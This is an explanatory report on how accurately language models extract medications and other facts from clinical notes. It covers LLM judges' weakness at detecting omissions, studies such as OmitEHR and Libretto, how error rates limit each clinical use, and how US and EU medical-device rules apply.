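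Having another model check the output costs far less than paying experts. Simpler automatic measures, which compare the wording of two texts, don't work well enough. In their review, *Testing and evaluation of generative large language models in electronic health record*, Du, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found no automatic text measure that correlated strongly with human evaluation.

A model acting as judge can compare meanings instead, but it is much better at detecting wrong content than missing content. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (August 2026) tested this on notes written from transcripts of medical consultations. The researchers made 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean note and a copy in which one fact had been removed, added or altered.

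They tried eight versions of the judge, which differed in what it had to check, how it answered and how many times they asked it. The judges scored the flawed note below the clean one in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Ties counted as half, and guessing would give 50%.

In practice, a judge must assess a single note without a clean copy for comparison, which is even harder. The two judges that gave yes-or-no verdicts on completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the clean notes. Rewording the prompt and asking eight times made little difference.

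Splitting the search for omissions into specific questions helped. The judge first listed the facts in the transcript, then checked whether each one was in the note. One version, which checked each fact separately, detected 24.6% of the omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of clean notes. Another, which listed and checked the facts in a single request, detected 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%. Even the second version missed nearly two thirds of the omissions, and both performed poorly when the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note.

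The researchers work at Composo, a company that runs such judges, and one of the clinicians who validated the results was also an author. But the judge that Composo uses in production was among those that performed poorly, so commercial bias probably doesn't explain the main finding.

The study also audited 98 notes, drawn from two public datasets, that researchers use as reference answers. Every note had at least one material discrepancy with its transcript, with an average of 10.7 per note in one dataset and 7.1 in the other. Many of the discrepancies were omissions, some of which a clinician might reasonably make, so the count partly reflects a strict standard.

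An imperfect judge can still help to estimate how many notes contain omissions if its error rates are known. If it flags a share $f$ of all notes, detects a share $s$ of those with omissions and wrongly flags a share $a$ of the clean ones, the estimated share with omissions is

$$r=\frac{f-a}{s-a}.$$

With the judge that detects 36.9% of omissions with 6.2% false alarms, the estimated share of a hospital's notes with omissions is 19% if the judge flags 12% of them and 25% if it flags 14%. With a yes-or-no judge that detects 42.3% with 32.1% false alarms, the estimate is 19% if it flags 34% of notes and 38% if it flags 36%. For the second judge, a two-point change in the flag rate, which could easily be chance, doubles the estimate.

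The judge's error rates also have to be measured on notes similar to those it will assess. In the same study, the thresholds that worked on the test pairs did not work on notes from commercial products. A hospital that wants to use a judge this way therefore needs people to label some notes so that it can measure the judge's errors.

In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) derived labels from summaries that doctors had already written. For 5,000 hospital admissions, they had GPT-5-mini mark which sentences from the original notes were reflected in the doctor's summary of the stay. They then trained a smaller model on these 2.9 million sentences to predict what doctors tend to include. To evaluate a new summary written by a language model, the system ranks the sentences in the patient's notes by importance, and another model checks whether the summary covers the top 100.

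Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked omissions for each of 25 summaries. At least one clinician confirmed 56.4% of the 250 omissions as clinically meaningful, and both confirmed 28.4%. For a similar system in which GPT-5-mini judged importance directly, the figures were 33.2% and 6.8%. Checking a summary cost between $0.03 and $0.13.

Those percentages measure precision, so they don't show how many omissions the system missed. Lin and colleagues did not measure recall because the clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per admission. Each suggestion came with an explanation written by a language model, which may have influenced the clinicians, and the study included no deliberately wrong suggestions to test how readily they agreed. A system trained on doctors' summaries will also tend to overlook whatever doctors habitually leave out.

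A medication table is easier to check than a summary because it should list every drug in the note, so nobody has to judge which ones are important. Ordinary software can search the note for each name in a drug dictionary and flag any it finds that are missing from the table. It would catch a missing "lisinopril", but not if the note misspelt the name, so a person still has to read some notes in full.

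## Which clinical uses the error rates permit

A drug missing from a table of 10,000 patients barely changes a researcher's result, but a drug missing from one patient's discharge list can send that patient back to hospital. How accurate a system must be therefore depends on what people do with its output and on whether anyone would notice a mistake in time. This table ranks five uses by what an error costs, starting with the cheapest:

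| Use | Most damaging error | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Research table | errors that are commoner in one group of patients | a researcher who checks a sample |
| Disease registry | missed patients, or an error rate that changes over time | registry staff, perhaps years later |
| Searching a chart for a clinician | "not mentioned" when a note does mention it | the clinician, but only by reading the notes |
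| Drafting a medication list | a missing drug, or a stopped drug listed as current | the clinician who checks the draft, or the patient |
| Automatic alert | a missing drug, so that no alert appears | probably nobody |

### Research tables and registries

Random errors mostly make the differences a study finds look smaller. Suppose 20% of patients who take a drug get a rash, compared with 10% of those who don't, and the two groups are the same size. If the model puts a random 10% of each group in the other group, the measured rates become 19% and 11%, so the drug still looks harmful, but less so.

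Errors tied to the type of patient are worse, because they can make a drug seem to have an effect when it has none. Suppose a study has 1,000 healthier patients, of whom 5% die, and 1,000 sicker ones, of whom 20% die. Half of each group take a drug that has no effect on survival, so the death rate is 12.5% with or without it. If the model misses the drug in 30% of the sicker patients who take it, perhaps because their medication lists are longer, the table will show a death rate of 11.2% for patients on the drug and 13.5% for the rest, and the drug will seem to save lives. A bigger study would make the false result look more certain. Adjusting for how ill the patients were would fix this example, but only if the researcher thought of it and had a good measure of illness.

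That pattern of errors is realistic, since a small model in the medication reconciliation benchmark missed far more of patients' drugs when they took many.

A registry has the same problem over a longer period, since a change of model can look like a change in the patients. Missed patients matter more if staff use the registry to invite people to trials or check-ups.

*Development of a large language model clinical variable extraction pipeline* (Fisher, Lakshmi and colleagues, 2026) describes a research table on lymphedema, a chronic swelling caused by poor lymph drainage. Diagnosis codes identified 6,090 possible patients at Stanford, with about 2.5 million notes. A text search kept the 149,332 notes containing the word "lymphedema". GPT-5 then discarded notes that did not discuss the condition, which left 32,288 notes on 2,858 patients. The model summarised each note, combined the summaries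 into one account per patient and extracted 22 variables from these texts.

With zero-shot prompts, accuracy was above 90% for every variable except compression wraps (78%) and pneumatic pumps, which squeeze the limb to move fluid out (82%). The model had applied the wrong criteria for what counted as a wrap or a pump. The team added examples to the prompt for wraps and clarified the wording of the prompt for pumps. In the final check against the original notes, GPT-5 was right about wraps for 25 of 25 patients and about pumps for 23 of 25. An average over all the variables would have hidden the original errors, which would have made any comparison of the two treatments unreliable.

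The overall accuracy of 98% against the original notes comes from those same 25 patients, so it is less certain than it looks. Even 25 correct answers out of 25 would be compatible with a true accuracy of 86%. The reviewers could also see the model's answers while checking them.

GPT-5's filter probably lost some facts as well. Reviewers found useful information in 3 of 100 discarded notes. That rate would mean about 3,500 such notes in the whole set, though the same facts often appear in a patient's other notes.

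Only 13 of 100 notes gave the stage of the disease. The prompt for the last step allowed GPT-5 to answer that it was unsure, but it supplied a stage in 11 cases where the summary gave none, and 3 of these were wrong. Fisher and colleagues thought the extra stages were worth the errors. That is defensible, but a separate column for inferred stages would let other researchers leave them out.

### What expert chart reviewers need

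For *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026), Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues spent eight months building an extraction tool, Libretto, with seven cancer research teams. The teams tried 14 tasks on real notes with GPT-5 mini and ran into obstacles in 12. Sivaraman and colleagues saw no hallucinations, although they didn't measure accuracy. Most of the trouble came from explaining to the model what the experts wanted.

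The experts were poor at guessing which tasks would be hard. One expected cancer stage to be easy to extract, but it was among the most difficult, because notes contain different kinds of stage and the stage changes over time. Extracting the reasons patients missed a colonoscopy needed almost no extra work. In one case the model identified temporary housing as a barrier.

Experts also know which notes to trust. One expert took the date of diagnosis only from pathology reports, because other doctors' notes often give the wrong date. Another relied on the diagnostic section of a pathology report and ignored the clinical history. A prompt can include such rules, but they fail when a report lacks the expected headings. Some questions remained unsolved, such as whether a cancer had come back, because answering them requires comparing several notes, and Libretto extracted facts from each piece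 of text separately. One early prompt returned more than 300 entries for a single patient, most of them duplicates.

The researchers preferred to check a few patients, adjust the prompt and check a few more. This finds faults quickly, but it can't give an accuracy figure because the prompt keeps changing. They would still need to freeze the prompt and check a separate random sample before publishing.

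### Searching a chart for a clinician

A clinician who asks "Is this patient on an anticoagulant?" can check a "yes" by opening the note it came from. Libretto highlights the words behind each entry, and its users found this extremely useful. A wrong "no" is more dangerous because there is no source passage to check. The tool should at least list the notes it searched, and a clinician about to operate should not rely on the "no".

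*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) notes that live use of language models in hospitals was still limited, and describes an assistant that runs on a European university hospital's own computers. After a one-month pilot with 28 doctors, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it in five months, mostly to find information or to help with documentation. They sent less feedback than the pilot users had, so a fall in reported errors doesn't show that the tool has improved. The hospital has to check a sample of answers itself.

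### Drafting a medication list

Suppose a hospital has a model draft 1,000 discharge lists with eight drugs each. Assume that 2.8% of the entries are wrong or missing, as in *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, and that a clinician checks every list and catches half the errors. The number of errors left is

$$1{,}000\times 8\times 0.028\times(1-0.5)=112.$$

If one entry in 20 is an anticoagulant and errors are equally likely for every drug, the results for different standards of review are:

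| Share of errors caught | Errors left | Errors left that involve an anticoagulant |
|---|---|---|
| none | 224 | 11 |
| 50% | 112 | 6 |
| 80% | 45 | 2 |
| 95% | 11 | 0 or 1 |

Almost half of the errors in that dataset's discharge medications were omissions, so with 50% caught, two or three of the 1,000 patients would have an anticoagulant missing from their list. A missing anticoagulant can lead to a stroke. Lists that doctors write by hand also contain errors, so a hospital should measure and compare both error rates before it decides.

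It is plausible to assume that reviewers catch half of a model's errors. When Goel and colleagues had experts correct a model's medication labels, the changes in precision and recall imply that the experts removed about 58% of the false entries and 47% of the omissions. Some of the remaining "errors" were probably disagreements about labelling rules, so the experts may have done better. But they were annotators whose whole job was to find mistakes, and a doctor busy discharging patients may do worse.

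Review also takes much of the time the model saves. Sivaraman and colleagues cite an estimate that a language model extracted facts from pathology reports more than 30 times faster than people did. The saving was much smaller in Goel and colleagues' study, where an expert corrected every document. At their speed, 1,000 summaries would take roughly 190 hours. Checking only the discharge list would be quicker, but the reviewer would still have to read the note to find what is missing.

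Reviewers may also trust a neat, fluent list too much. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, calls this automation bias. The term covers both following wrong advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared, and the guidance warns that the bias gets worse when a decision is urgent. The paper it cites for this dates from 2004, before language models could write a convincing medication list.

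There is little measured evidence on language models. Goel and colleagues' results suggest at most a small effect on careful annotators. A hospital could test its own clinicians by planting known errors in copies of old drafts and counting how many they catch. The planted errors should include missing drugs as well as wrong ones.

### Automatic alerts and fixed rules

An alert about a dangerous combination of warfarin and a new antibiotic can appear only if warfarin is on the medication list. If the model missed it, the clinician sees no alert and may assume the antibiotic is safe. A false entry usually does less harm because the clinician can dismiss the alert, although too many false alerts lead people to ignore real ones. The safest design is to keep the existing alerts based on prescription records and use extracted drugs only to add more, so that the model's omissions can't remove an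 existing alert.

Developers can also limit the model to extracting facts and leave the judgement to fixed rules. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* (Trujillo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 300 ambulance records of children in cardiac arrest. The tool looks for mistakes after the emergency, as a safety audit rather than a live alert. GPT-5.4 mini extracts facts such as the child's weight and the time and dose of epinephrine (adrenaline). Ordinary code checked by experts then decides whether there was an error.

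The recommended dose is 0.01 mg per kilogram, or 0.2 mg for a 20 kg child. The rules class twice that dose as a mild overdose and ten times that dose as a severe one. The arithmetic is reliable, but the result depends on what the model extracts. If the child's record mentions a single 0.2 mg dose twice and the model adds the two together, the code will report a mild overdose that never happened.

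Trujillo and colleagues compared this design with two others in which the model made the decision itself:

| Design | Overdose, precision | Overdose, recall | Delay, precision | Delay, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides in one step | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Model decides in several steps | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Model extracts, rules decide | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.98 |

For every 100 real overdoses, the one-step model would find 90 and raise 35 false alarms. The version with rules would find 79 and raise 14. A safety team with little time might prefer the version with rules, but it would miss 11 more overdoses.

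Most of the model-related failures came from extraction, which caused missed events in 22 records, often because a value was empty or in an unexpected format. Faulty logic caused only 6 misses. A system like this should send a record with missing facts to a person instead of treating it as clean.

The exact scores are uncertain because the paper reports conflicting figures. The abstract gives an accuracy of 97.9% for overdoses and 91.6% for delays, but the main results give 85% and 94%. The paper also reports a statistical comparison that found no difference between the several-step and rule-based designs, but its table shows one. The time saving is easier to believe. Specialists took more than 10 minutes to review a two-page record, while the system took less than one minute.

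### When the software counts as a medical device

In the United States, software that supports clinical decisions is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as scans or heart traces.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It offers recommendations to a health professional without replacing their judgement.
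4. It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's nonbinding guidance lists medication reconciliation notices, drug interaction warnings and discharge papers as examples that can qualify. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because the clinician has no time to check. Software that gives recommendations to patients counts as a device. The FDA also recommends that the output identify missing data and that the inputs include everything important. Complete inputs would be hard to guarantee if a model extracted the drug list from notes.

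The European Union's rules are stricter for some of these uses. MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), from a group representing the member states, does not count software intended only for registers or epidemiological studies as a medical device, because it does not serve individual patients. Simple record search is also exempt, but a search that uses language processing for a medical purpose can count as a device. A module in a hospital's record system that flags drug interactions counts, so the same alert could be exempt in the United States and regulated in Europe. A tool that drafts medication lists for treatment probably counts too, since it creates medical information for a medical purpose.

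In the EU, the potential for harm affects software's risk class, but not whether it counts as a device. Under Rule 11, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It moves to class IIb if a resulting decision could seriously worsen a patient's health or lead to surgery, and to class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm.

Rule 11 may soon change, as the European Commission has proposed matching the classes more closely to clinical risk, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The European Parliament's health committee largely kept the Commission's wider proposal (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*), and the full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026 (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026). Medical devices that use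 AI also remain fully subject to the EU's AI Act, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. The act's requirements for high-risk systems begin to apply to these devices on 2 August 2028, according to another law firm, COBALT.
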